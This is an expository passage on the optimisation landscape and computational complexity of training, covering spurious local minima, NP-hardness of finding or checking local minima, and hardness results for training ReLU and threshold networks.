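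This example has no noise, and its three measurements determine the matrix's three distinct entries, so solving three linear equations would find Z. Zhang and colleagues also prove that for almost any pair of vectors x and z, some set of measurements with δ < 1 makes x a strict bad minimum when z is the truth. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* (Zhang and Sojoudi, 2019) proves that, for matrices of this form, δ < 1/2 is necessary and sufficient for recovery from any starting point. According to Zhang and colleagues, δ is usually between 0.99 and 0.9999 for fixed measurements in applications, far above this threshold.

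### When more data don't help

For a smooth loss, a large enough random sample eventually brings the slopes and curvatures close to their population values. If the loss has kinks, the curvatures may never get close. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with

H(t) = −t² + ā|t|,

where ā is the average of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The population objective is −t², which has a maximum at 0 and no minimum. But whenever ā is positive, H is above zero for 0 < |t| < ā, so 0 is a local minimum. This has probability 1/2 for every n. More data only make the dip smaller. With n = 10,000, a typical positive ā is about 0.01, and the dip then lies between two humps at t = ±0.005 whose height is 0.000025.

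Smoothing the kink restores the usual behaviour, in which a local minimum becomes less likely as n grows. Replacing |t| with √(t² + s²), which is smooth for any s > 0, makes the curvature at 0 equal to −2 + ā/s, so a local minimum appears there only if ā > 2s. For s = 0.01, the probability of this is 42 per cent with n = 100, about 2 per cent with n = 10,000 and about 0.003 per cent with n = 40,000.

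The same effect occurs in robust phase retrieval, which recovers a vector x\* in d dimensions, up to its sign, from the squares of n random Gaussian measurements aᵢ·x\*. The objective is the average of |(aᵢ·x)² − (aᵢ·x\*)²|. The population objective is benign. If x\* has length 1, the global minima are at ±x\*, there is a local maximum at 0, and the strict saddles form a sphere of radius about 0.44 perpendicular to x\*. However, each term of the empirical objective has a kink wherever its two squares are equal. The kinks of d measurements can meet at a point, and if they outweigh the combined slope of the other terms, the objective rises in every direction from that point.

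A rough version of Wang and colleagues' calculation shows how the number of these minima depends on n. There are on the order of nᵈ ways to choose d measurements. About 1/n of the meeting points lie within a distance of order 1/√n from the sphere of saddles. Near the sphere, the slopes of the other terms add up to a random vector of length about √n. The kinks can balance this vector only if it falls in a region of fixed size, which happens with probability about n^(−d/2). Multiplying the three factors gives n^(d/2 − 1), so the expected number of bad minima grows at least in proportion to n for d = 4, and at least as fast as n⁴ for d = 10.

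Wang and colleagues also calculate the second moment, which shows that the large average does not come from rare datasets with very many minima. For any fixed d of at least 4, the probability of at least one bad minimum stays above 0.136 as n grows. The true figure is probably higher, since in their experiments with d = 4 and between 12 and 64 measurements, more than half of the random datasets had a bad minimum.

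The theorem assumes noiseless Gaussian measurements and a fixed dimension. Wang and colleagues conjecture that other non-smooth versions of matrix recovery behave the same way. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks with squared loss, although their empirical objectives also have kinks wherever an example lies exactly on the boundary between switching a neuron on and off.

These minima seem to do little harm to training. In a problem with d = 100, Wang and colleagues started a noisy version of gradient descent near the sphere of saddles, where the bad minima in their proof cluster. It recovered x\* much more often at about four measurements per dimension, and commonly with more. However, the search for bad minima used d = 4, so nobody has checked how many there were in the problems that gradient descent solved.

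## How hard is it to find or recognise a minimum of a general non-convex function?

The bad minima described so far belong to particular networks and datasets, and each remedy, such as extra width, a different loss or a skip connection, works only under certain conditions. A universal remedy would rewrite any non-convex objective so that descent could not get stuck. Complexity theory limits what such a procedure can do. These limits apply even to polynomials of degree four, and a linear network with only two weights, v and w, already has an objective of that degree, (1 − vw)².

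"Minimising a function" can mean four different tasks:

1. find a global minimum
2. check whether a given point is a local minimum
3. decide whether the function has a local minimum at all
4. find a local minimum.

A fast method for recognising local minima need not give a fast method for finding them, or vice versa. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) point out in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* that a test for local minima doesn't show where to look for them. Conversely, an algorithm might always find local minima that are easy to verify, even if others are hard to verify.

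### Finding a global minimum

Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, shows that the first task is NP-hard for quartics, using a puzzle about stones. Given n stones with whole-number weights a₁, …, aₙ, can one divide them into two piles of equal weight? This puzzle is NP-hard, and the following function encodes it:

f(x) = [Σxᵢ⁴ − (1/n)(Σxᵢ²)²] + (Σaᵢxᵢ)⁴ + (1 − x₁)⁴.

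None of the three parts can be negative, so f is zero only where all three are zero. The first part is zero only if all the xᵢ have the same absolute value, and the last only if x₁ = 1, so every xᵢ must be 1 or −1. The middle part is then zero only if the signs split the stones into two groups of equal weight. For weights 1, 2 and 3, f is zero at (1, 1, −1), but for weights 1, 2 and 4 the total is odd, so f is positive everywhere. An algorithm that found the global minimum of every quartic would therefore solve every stone puzzle.

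The puzzle is hard only when the weights have many digits, because a known method solves it in time roughly proportional to the total weight. The later results in this section don't depend on large numbers.

### Checking a point

Calculus gives two quick tests for whether a point is a local minimum of a smooth function. The gradient must be zero, and the Hessian must have no negative eigenvalue. A point that meets both conditions is called a second-order point. If the gradient is zero and every eigenvalue is positive, the point is a local minimum. The tests are inconclusive when the gradient is zero and the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved that no polynomial-time test can decide every such case unless P = NP.

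Murty and Kabadi's proof uses copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix D is copositive if xᵀDx ≥ 0 for every vector x with no negative entries. The origin is a local minimum of xᵀDx over such vectors exactly when D is copositive, because multiplying x by t multiplies the value by t², so if the value is negative anywhere, it is also negative at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Murty and Kabadi show that testing copositivity is hard by encoding the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

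Copositivity is hard to test because a negative value may require a particular combination of variables. Let D have n − 1.5 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. Then xᵀDx is positive for any nonzero x with at least one zero entry, but equals −n/2 when all n entries are 1. So with 100 variables, a search that set even one of them to zero would find no negative value. In this example, the eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue has equal entries, so it is itself a suitable x. In general, such eigenvectors have entries of both signs, whereas x must have no negative entries, and nobody knows a fast way to find a suitable x.

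The restriction on signs is easy to remove. Replacing each xᵢ by uᵢ² gives an unconstrained quartic,

h(u) = Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼuᵢ²uⱼ²,

whose origin is a local minimum exactly when D is copositive. Every first and second derivative of h is zero at the origin, whatever D is. The origin is therefore always a second-order point, and the quick tests can't tell whether it is a minimum.

Murty and Kabadi complained that many textbooks and software manuals gave the impression that algorithms for non-convex problems converge to a local minimum, when even checking whether they have reached one can be intractable.

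This is a worst-case result, and random instances can be much easier. Murty and Kabadi asked how often the origin is a local minimum of h when D has ones on the diagonal and random entries elsewhere, and they suspected that it rarely is. A short calculation supports this for large symmetric matrices whose other entries are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Setting three variables to 1 and the rest to 0 makes h negative if the three entries linking them add up to less than −1.5, which happens with a probability of about 7 per cent. With 300 variables there are 100 separate triples, so the probability that none of them makes h negative is below 0.1 per cent.

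### Deciding whether a local minimum exists

A function can have local minima even if the origin isn't one of them. *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) gives the example 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂² with x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. The origin is not a local minimum, because the value at (0, t) is −2t². But (1, 0) is a local minimum, because the function is zero there and equals 2x₂(x₁ − x₂), which is never negative near that point. Murty and Kabadi's result about the origin therefore doesn't settle whether it is hard to decide if a function has a local minimum.

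Ahmadi and Zhang settle it with a reduction from the stable set problem. A stable set in a graph is a set of vertices, no two of which share an edge. Deciding whether a graph has a stable set of size r is NP-hard. For a graph with adjacency matrix A (1 for each pair of vertices that share an edge, 0 otherwise), they define

p(x) = (x²)ᵀ(k(A + I) − J)x²,

where x² is the vector of squared entries, I is the identity matrix, J is the matrix of all ones and k is a number to choose.

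If m vertices form a stable set, setting xᵢ² = t for each of them and the other entries to zero gives p = m(k − m)t², which is negative if m > k. So if the graph has a stable set larger than k, p is negative at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Conversely, a theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that p is never negative if no stable set is larger than k.

The smallest interesting graph is the path 1 — 2 — 3. Its largest stable set is {1, 3}, of size 2. With k = 2.5,

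p = 1.5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴) + 3x₁²x₂² + 3x₂²x₃² − 2x₁²x₃².

The only negative term is smaller than the first and third quartic terms together, since 2x₁²x₃² ≤ x₁⁴ + x₃⁴. So p is positive everywhere except at the origin, which is a strict local minimum and the global minimum.

With k = 1.5,

p = 0.5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴) + x₁²x₂² + x₂²x₃² − 2x₁²x₃².

Now p = −t⁴ at (t, 0, t), so the origin is not a local minimum. No other point is one either:

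- If x₁ or x₃ is zero, the negative term vanishes. Then p is positive, and shrinking x towards the origin lowers it.
- If neither is zero, consider the part of the Hessian that involves only x₁ and x₃. Where the gradient is zero, this part has diagonal entries 4x₁² and 4x₃² and off-diagonal entries −8x₁x₃. Its determinant is −48x₁²x₃², so the curvature is negative in some direction.

Ahmadi and Zhang prove that, for every graph and every k that isn't a whole number, p has no local minimum exactly when the largest stable set has at least k vertices. With k = r − ½, deciding whether p has a local minimum therefore also decides whether the graph has a stable set of r vertices. The path has a stable set of 2 vertices but not of 3, so p has no local minimum when k = 1.5 and has one when k = 2.5.

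Unlike in the stones problem, the hardness here doesn't come from long numbers, because the coefficients of p are smaller than twice the number of vertices. Ahmadi and Zhang add that the existence problem is probably not even in NP. If it were, there would always be a short proof when a graph has no large stable set, which would imply that NP equals co-NP (the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates).

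### Finding a local minimum

When p has no local minimum, it decreases without bound. An ordinary training loss can't do this, because it is never negative. A fairer test is a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, which always has a global minimum, and that is also a local minimum. In 1992, Pardalos and Vavasis put the simplest such case on a list of seven open problems. They asked how hard it is to find a local minimum of a quadratic function on a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides.

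Ahmadi and Zhang showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a local minimum of a general non-convex function. Under the same condition, no such algorithm can always find even a point within distance cⁿ of a local minimum, where c is any constant and n is the number of variables. With c = 2 and n = 100, this distance is about 10³⁰.

The proof uses the stable set matrix again. Write M = k(A + I) − J, and minimise sᵀMs over vectors s whose entries are non-negative and add up to at most N. If every stable set is smaller than k, the origin is the only local minimum, because the function is positive everywhere else and decreases along every line towards the origin. If some stable set is larger than k, every local minimum lies on the far face, where the entries add up to exactly N. For the path with N = 10, the local minimum is at the origin when k = 2.5. When k = 1.5,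 the far face includes (5, 0, 5), where the function equals −25. Even an approximate local minimum therefore shows whether the graph has a stable set larger than k, because it is near either the origin or the far face. Moving the far face outwards allows for larger errors, and N needs only about n log c digits, so the problem remains short to write down.

The result doesn't depend on extremely distant faces, since getting within a distance of 0.99√n of a local minimum is still NP-hard when the coefficients are whole numbers no larger than 2n. Ahmadi and Zhang also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a problem has a unique local minimum and return it if so. A unique local minimum on a polytope is also the global one, so even this simple kind of benign landscape can be hard to recognise.

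For some classes of problems, local minima are easier to find than global ones. Ahmadi and Zhang cite work by Moré and Vavasis on the concave knapsack problem, for which a polynomial-time algorithm finds a local minimum, but finding the global one is NP-hard.

Cubic polynomials are another exception. Ahmadi and Zhang give a polynomial-time test of whether a point is a local minimum of a cubic. They also show how to find a local minimum, or show that none exists, by solving polynomially many semidefinite programs. These are convex problems whose unknown is a matrix, and standard methods solve them efficiently to high accuracy.

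| Task, for a polynomial without constraints | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a second-order point | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Check a local minimum | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Decide whether a critical point exists | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether a second-order point exists | Polynomial time | Semidefinite programs | NP-hard |
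| Decide whether a local minimum exists | Polynomial time | Semidefinite programs | NP-hard |

Critical points of a cubic are harder to find than its local minima, even though every local minimum is a critical point. In a cubic of the form Σyᵢqᵢ(x), where each qᵢ is quadratic, the derivative with respect to yᵢ is qᵢ(x). Finding a critical point therefore means solving all the equations qᵢ(x) = 0, which is NP-hard in general.

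The cubic exception is of little use for training. A polynomial of degree exactly three takes arbitrarily low values, so no loss that stays above zero can be one. The tables in Zhang (2020), *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization*, also show that the exception no longer holds once linear constraints are added.

### A dent in one of many cells

All these hardness results assume that P ≠ NP. Another kind of lower bound needs no such assumption, but applies only to algorithms that learn about a function by evaluating it at chosen points. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Lower Bound I* cite a 1983 book by Nemirovski and Yudin as the classic reference. Nesterov gives a short proof.

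Let f be a function on the unit cube in d dimensions, and suppose that changing every coordinate by at most h changes f by at most Lh. The goal is to find a point whose value is within ε of the minimum. Divide the cube into pᵈ equal cells of side 1/p, and let an opponent answer 0 to every evaluation. If the algorithm stops before trying every cell, the opponent picks a cell that contains neither an evaluated point nor the point the algorithm returns, and declares that f is zero except for a dent in that cell. The cell's centre is 1/(2p) from its edge, so the dent can be L/(2p) deep. The opponent's earlier answers remain correct, but the value at the returned point is L/(2p) above the minimum.

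The error exceeds ε whenever p is less than L/(2ε). The algorithm therefore needs about

(L/2ε)ᵈ

evaluations in the worst case. With L = 2, ε = 0.01 and d = 10, this is 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. At a billion evaluations a second, they would take more than 3,000 years.

Gradients don't help, because all of f's derivatives are zero outside the dent. Rounding off the dent's corners to make f smooth changes little. Random guessing doesn't help much either, since N guesses hit a given cell with probability at most N/pᵈ. In the worst case, a plain grid search is about as good as any method.

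Every point on the flat part of f is a bad local minimum, as with the negative weights in (1 − ReLU(w))². The same bound applies to any procedure that removes these minima using only evaluations of f, because rewriting f and then minimising the result is itself an algorithm for minimising f. The two steps together need about (L/2ε)ᵈ evaluations.

The bound is less relevant to neural networks than it may seem. The class includes functions whose values in one cell give no information about their values in the next, whereas a training objective has an explicit formula whose structure an algorithm can use. For such algorithms, the relevant barrier is NP-hardness.

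### Three demands on a rewriting

Suppose that a procedure turns every objective F in some class into a new objective G, together with a rule that translates points of G into parameters for F. An ideal removal procedure would have three properties:

- Computing G and the translation rule takes polynomial time.
- G has a local minimum, and every local minimum of G translates into a global minimum of F.
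- Some algorithm finds a local minimum of G in polynomial time.

With all three properties, one could find a global minimum of F in polynomial time by computing G, finding a local minimum of G and translating it back to F. If minimising the functions in the class is NP-hard, every removal procedure for that class must therefore lack at least one of the properties, unless P = NP. The same holds for finding a minimum approximately, if the approximation is good enough to answer the underlying yes-or-no question.

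Two of the properties are easy to achieve without the third. If x\* is a global minimum of F, then G(x) = ‖x − x\*‖² is convex and trivial to minimise, and its only local minimum is x\*. But writing G down requires knowing x\*. For the concave knapsack problem, leaving F unchanged takes no computation and F's local minima are easy to find, but they need not be global. Some rewritings that add parameters have the first two properties but not the third.

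The third property is a real restriction, because removing every bad local minimum doesn't make the remaining minima easy to find. Ahmadi and Zhang proved that finding any local minimum can be NP-hard, even for a quadratic function over a polytope.

The conflict applies to NP-hard classes of objectives, which include some classes of network-training problems. It doesn't apply to classes that aren't NP-hard, such as the convex objectives of single neurons with the matching loss. Because it concerns whole classes, it also doesn't rule out a rewriting that works on the instances that matter.

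The argument depends on P ≠ NP, which remains unproved as of early December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see it proved in his lifetime. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published a day later, reported no solution to P versus NP. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but an Oxford researcher quoted by 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, said that P versus NP still needs new methods.

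Fortnow's post also explains why settling whether P = NP might change little in practice. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems might still be too slow to use. If P ≠ NP, neural networks and other methods may still work well on the problems people care about.

### Why gradient methods don't contradict this

Many guarantees for gradient methods promise an approximate second-order point in polynomial time. This is a point where the gradient is shorter than some ε and no curvature is below some −γ. A counting argument shows why such points are easy to reach. Suppose that F is bounded below, that its curvature never exceeds β in size, and that its third derivative in any direction never exceeds ρ. Then:

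- If the gradient is longer than ε, a gradient step of size 1/β lowers F by at least ε²/(2β).
- If some curvature is below −γ, moving a distance of 2γ/ρ in that direction (or the opposite one, whichever isn't initially uphill) lowers F by at least 2γ³/(3ρ²).

F can't keep falling by these amounts indefinitely, so the method soon reaches a point where neither case applies. With β = ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the smaller of the two decreases is 0.00005. If F starts one unit above its lowest value, the method therefore takes at most 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of parameters. Gradient methods with added noise can find the directions of negative curvature without computing the Hessian, but they take some extra steps.

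This is consistent with the hardness results, because a second-order point need not be a local minimum. The origin is a second-order point of Ahmadi and Zhang's quartic p for every graph and every k, since all the second derivatives vanish there. A method that starts at the origin therefore stops at once, whatever the graph's stable sets are. A method can also stop at points near the origin. For the path with k = 1.5, the value at (0.1, 0, 0.1) is negative, which proves that the origin is not a minimum. Yet the gradient at that point has length 0.003 and the lowest curvature is −0.06, so a method with the tolerances above would stop there. A few random starts would find a descent direction on such a small graph, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one on large graphs.

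The hardness result for the polytope problems has the same limitation. With constraints, the counterpart of a critical point is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, where no permitted direction lowers the function to first order. Ahmadi and Zhang note that the origin is always a KKT point of their problems, so their proof does not show that KKT points are hard to find. Murty and Kabadi had already recommended that algorithms pursue a more modest goal than a guaranteed local minimum: a sequence of points that converges to a KKT point while the function value falls.

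According to the table, deciding whether a quartic has an exact second-order point is NP-hard. This is also compatible with the counting argument, because the quartics in the hardness proof are unbounded below when they have no second-order point, so descent can continue forever.

On a benign landscape with strict saddles, every second-order point is a global minimum, so reaching one is enough. A polynomial time bound also requires a quantitative version of this condition. Away from the global minima, the slope or the negative curvature must be large enough to detect in polynomially many steps, and close to them, descent must converge quickly. If every objective in a class met this condition, with constants such as β and ρ similarly controlled, gradient methods would minimise them all in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, any NP-hard class of smooth objectives that are bounded below must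 include some with bad local minima, degenerate saddles, or slopes and curvatures too small to detect in polynomially many steps.

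## How hard is it to train a neural network to its global minimum?

The quartics in the hardness proofs above encode puzzles directly, and they need not be the training objective of any neural network. To prove that network training is hard, the puzzle has to be encoded in the training data. Blum and Rivest did this in the late 1980s for a network with only three neurons, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. (An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and belongs to NP.) Judd had already proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network can fit given examples, even if the network only has to get two-thirds of them right. But Judd's networks had irregular connections and grew with the number of inputs, so simple networks might still have been easy to train.

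### From a puzzle to a training set

Blum and Rivest's network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron is on if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and off otherwise. The puzzle, called set splitting, is to decide whether one can divide a set of items into two parts so that no group in a given list of groups of those items lies entirely in one part.

The network has one input per item, which is 0 or 1. With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the training set is:

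| Input | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | + | starting point |
| 100, 010, 001 | − | one example per item |
| 110, 011 | + | one example per group |

Suppose the output is + only when both hidden neurons are on. The parts {1, 3} and {2} solve the puzzle and give the weights for the two hidden neurons. One neuron is on when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −½, so it is off for 100 and 001. The other is on when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −½, so it is off for 010. Both are on for the three positive examples, so the network fits the data.

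Conversely, any weights that fit the data solve the puzzle. Each item's example must turn off at least one hidden neuron, and the item goes into that neuron's part. Suppose one neuron were off for both 100 and 010. It is on at 000, so setting either input to 1 must lower its sum enough to turn it off. Setting both to 1 lowers the sum further, so the neuron is also off for 110. But 110 has the label +, so items 1 and 2 can't share a part. If we add the group {1, 3}, the puzzle has no solution, because two of the three items must share a part, so no weights fit the enlarged training set.

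Blum and Rivest add three inputs and six examples to force the output neuron to compute "both on". A fast algorithm for deciding whether this small network can fit given data would then solve every set-splitting puzzle.

The same paper shows that the difficulty of training depends on the choice of network. If the output neuron must be on when exactly one hidden neuron is on, training is again NP-complete, at least when inputs can take three values. But the output depends only on the sign of a product, (a·x + a₀)(b·x + b₀), which expands to a linear function of the inputs and their pairwise products. A single neuron that receives these products as extra inputs can therefore classify the same data, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. A problem with 100 inputs needs about 5,000 extra inputs.

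### One ReLU neuron, or several

Threshold neurons have no useful slope, so gradient descent can't train them anyway. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, prove that minimising the squared loss is NP-hard even for a single ReLU neuron. Their proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets, out of M given ones, that together contain every element. The neuron has one weight wᵢ per set, meant to be −1 if the set is chosen and 0 if not. There are two kinds of examples:

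- For each element, an example requires ReLU(1 + the sum of the weights of the sets containing it) = 0. The weights must therefore add up to −1 or less.
- For each set, an example requires ReLU(γ + wᵢ) = γ, where γ is a small positive number. Choosing the set violates this.

An extra input supplies the constants 1 and γ. Choosing a set adds γ² to the total loss, and lowering wᵢ further, from −γ to −1, adds nothing because the neuron already outputs zero for that set's example. The flat part of ReLU turns a continuous weight into an all-or-nothing choice. If γ is well below 1/M, slightly lowering many weights can't cover an element, so at least one of its sets must add the full γ² to the loss. The lowest total loss is then γ² times the size of the smallest cover.

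A refinement of this proof shows that it is NP-hard even to come within any constant factor of the lowest loss. If the neuron can fit the data exactly, however, linear programming can find the weights efficiently, because they only have to satisfy w·xᵢ = yᵢ for examples with a positive label and w·xᵢ ≤ 0 for those with label 0.

With two or more neurons, fitting even realizable data is NP-hard. For two neurons with weights wᵢ and uᵢ, Goel and colleagues' proof also reduces from set splitting. An example for each item requires ReLU(wᵢ) + ReLU(uᵢ) = 1, so at least one of the item's two weights is positive, and the item is placed in a part whose weight is positive. An example for each group requires ReLU(Σwᵢ) + ReLU(Σuᵢ) = 0, with the sums taken over the group. If all the group's items were in the same part, one of the sums would be positive and the equation would fail. Further examples force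 both output weights to be positive.

Getting within a small additive error of the global minimum is easier. For H neurons with bounded weights and labels, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within ε of the lowest average loss. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the data, times a factor exponential in H⁵/ε². This is polynomial when H and ε are fixed, but halving ε quadruples the exponent. Under a plausible assumption about a graph problem, no algorithm for training a single neuron can improve on the 1/ε² in the exponent if it must output a ReLU neuron.

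### Trying every activation pattern

An exact algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, reduce the non-convex problem to a long list of convex ones. With n examples, d inputs and H hidden neurons, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Absorb the size of each output weight into the neuron's incoming weights and bias, so that every output weight is 1 or −1. This leaves 2ᴴ combinations of signs.
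2. For each neuron, choose the examples on which it is active. A hyperplane must separate them from the others, so there are only about nᵈ choices, far fewer than 2ⁿ when d is small.
3. With the signs and the activation pattern fixed, the output is linear in the remaining weights. Minimise the loss subject to linear inequalities that keep each neuron on its chosen examples. For a convex loss, this is a convex problem.
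4. Repeat for every combination and keep the best result.

For the V-shaped data from earlier, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), a neuron can be active on six different subsets of the points. Two neurons, with four possible sign combinations for their output weights, give 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 convex problems. When both neurons are active on all three points, the lowest summed squared error is 2/3, the value at the bad local minimum. The lowest error is zero when one neuron is active only at 1, the other is active only at −1, and both output weights are positive. An algorithm that solves all 144 problems therefore finds the global minimum, even though the bad local minimum still exists.

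For n examples, d inputs and H hidden neurons, the running time is 2ᴴ · n^(dH), up to a polynomial factor. This is polynomial in n when d and H are fixed, but the exponent grows with both. For 1,000 examples, two inputs and five hidden neurons, the bound is already about 3 × 10³¹. For one hidden neuron on the 60,000 MNIST images, with 784 pixels each, it is about 10³⁷⁴⁶.

Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, repair a gap in step 2. Arora and colleagues bounded the number of splits by twice the number of ways to choose d of the n examples. That bound is too low for three points in three-dimensional space, where it gives 2 but a neuron can be active on any of the eight subsets. Arora and colleagues also did not explain how to list the splits efficiently. Brand and colleagues supply a method, and the exponent stays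 of the same order.

The dependence on d in the exponent seems unavoidable even for one neuron, unless 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, can be solved in less than exponential time. Arora and colleagues left open whether H could be removed from the exponent when d is fixed. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that it can't, unless P = NP, because training is NP-hard even with two-dimensional inputs. This holds even when the task is only to decide whether an exact fit exists.

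Their proof uses ridges that they call levees. Four ReLU neurons can form a levee that runs straight across the plane, with this cross-section:

```
           ____________          height 1
          /            \
 ________/              \________  height 0
        -2  -1        1   2
```

A cluster of 33 or 35 examples forces four neurons to form a levee at one of two or three permitted angles, so the angle can encode a choice. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that each given triple contains exactly one true variable. Each variable gets a levee with two possible angles, for true and false. Each triple gets a levee with three possible angles, one for each variable that could be the true one.

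Extra examples make each triple's choice of true variable consistent with the variables' truth values. An example with label 1 is placed where the levee for "v is false" would cross the levee for "v is this triple's true variable". The network outputs 2 there if both levees are present and 0 if neither is. An exact fit therefore needs exactly one of them, so v is the triple's true variable exactly when v is true. This means an exact fit exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

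For networks with one hidden layer and one output, the results fit together as follows:

| | Number of hidden neurons fixed | Number of hidden neurons unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs fixed | Polynomial time | NP-hard from two inputs upwards |
| Number of inputs unlimited | NP-hard even for one neuron | NP-hard |

Less is known about deeper networks. Brand and colleagues extend the enumeration to networks of any depth in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. They call it a major open problem whether every deep ReLU network of fixed size can be trained exactly in polynomial time.

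### When the weights are real numbers

Deciding whether a network with one output can reach a given loss is in NP. The signs of the output weights and the activation pattern serve as a short certificate, because once they are fixed, finding the remaining parameters is a convex problem. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that with two outputs the decision problem is probably not in NP.

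The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. For example, xy = 1 and x + y = 3 have the solution x ≈ 2.62, y ≈ 0.38, but no solution in fractions. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to this one, and a problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it is in the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be strictly larger.

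With two outputs, each hidden neuron has two output weights, and rescaling can set only one of them to ±1. The other still multiplies the hidden weights, so fixing the activation pattern no longer makes the problem convex. Bertschinger and colleagues use this product to build examples that encode xy = 1, and other examples encode x + y = z. Equations of these two forms are enough for ∃ℝ-completeness. The networks have two inputs, two outputs and one fully connected hidden layer, and the data have only 13 different labels. For some integer data, every exact fit needs irrational weights.

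An earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021), proves that training is ∃ℝ-complete for linear networks with one hidden layer and some connections missing. The hardness comes from the missing connections, since a fully connected linear network has no bad local minima under Kawaguchi's conditions, and a standard regression formula gives its global minimum.

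Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *Why ReLU?* that ReLU training is NP-complete at any depth if the number of digits in the weights may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The additional difficulty of ∃ℝ therefore comes from allowing weights of unlimited precision. Since computers store weights with a limited number of digits, it seems doubtful that this difficulty explains, as Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest, why people train networks with backpropagation and not with the powerful solvers available for NP-complete problems.

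The difficulty of training also depends on the activation function. If each layer squares its input, the number of digits roughly doubles with every layer, and an input of 3 becomes a number with about 500 million digits after 30 layers. For deep networks with polynomial activations of degree two or more, Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, even with weights of limited length. Their proof uses an unusual loss, however. For sigmoid networks with exact real weights, Bertschinger and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether any algorithm can always decide if a given loss is achievable.

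### Where the hardness stops

All these proofs fix the network in advance and choose the data to suit it. A wider network can make the same data easy. If a ReLU network has at least as many hidden neurons as examples, and no two examples have the same input but different labels, a simple procedure fits the data exactly:

1. Pick a direction in which all the inputs have different positions, and order the examples along it.
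2. Place the bend of the i-th neuron just before the i-th example, so that the neuron is active only on that example and later ones.
3. Set the output weights in order. Each one corrects its own example without disturbing the earlier ones.

The hard instances must therefore have more examples than neurons. For m triples and v variables, Froese and Hertrich's construction has 38m + 33v examples and 4(m + v) neurons, or between eight and ten examples per neuron. Difficulty depends on the width relative to the number of examples, not relative to the number of inputs. Blum and Rivest state that training stays NP-complete with n² hidden neurons for n inputs if the output must be + only when all the hidden neurons are on. But a single threshold neuron can separate any one binary input vector from all the others, so even there the data are easy to fit if there is a hidden neuron for each negative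 example.

The problem becomes hard again when the goal is to find the smallest adequate network. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the minimum number of hidden neurons in such networks is NP-hard, even with one input.

Another way around these hardness results is to drop the requirement that the answer be a network of the given form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that hardness of proper learning, which has this requirement, doesn't automatically carry over to improper learning, which allows any predictor. The pairwise products in Blum and Rivest's paper are an example of improper learning. For a single ReLU neuron, Goel and colleagues cite an improper method whose running time is exponential in 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

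Ordinary data may also be much easier to train on than the data in these proofs. Goel and colleagues call their training sets "pathological". Bertschinger and colleagues mention the art gallery problem, which is to find the smallest number of guards who can watch over a whole building. This problem is also ∃ℝ-complete, but specialised heuristics solve it well in practice.

### Hardness and bad local minima

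A neural network can be easy to train to its global minimum even when its training loss has bad local minima. The loss of a single ReLU neuron can have them even on realizable data, meaning data that some choice of weights fits exactly, but a linear program can find such weights. The losses of wide ReLU networks also have bad local minima, but a three-step procedure finds an exact fit in polynomial time.

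Hardness alone also doesn't prove that bad local minima exist, because global minima might be hard to find even if every local minimum were global. We can conclude even less about descent from Blum and Rivest's theorem, because the number of misclassified examples changes only in jumps as the weights of a threshold network vary. Almost every setting of the weights is therefore a local minimum, whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

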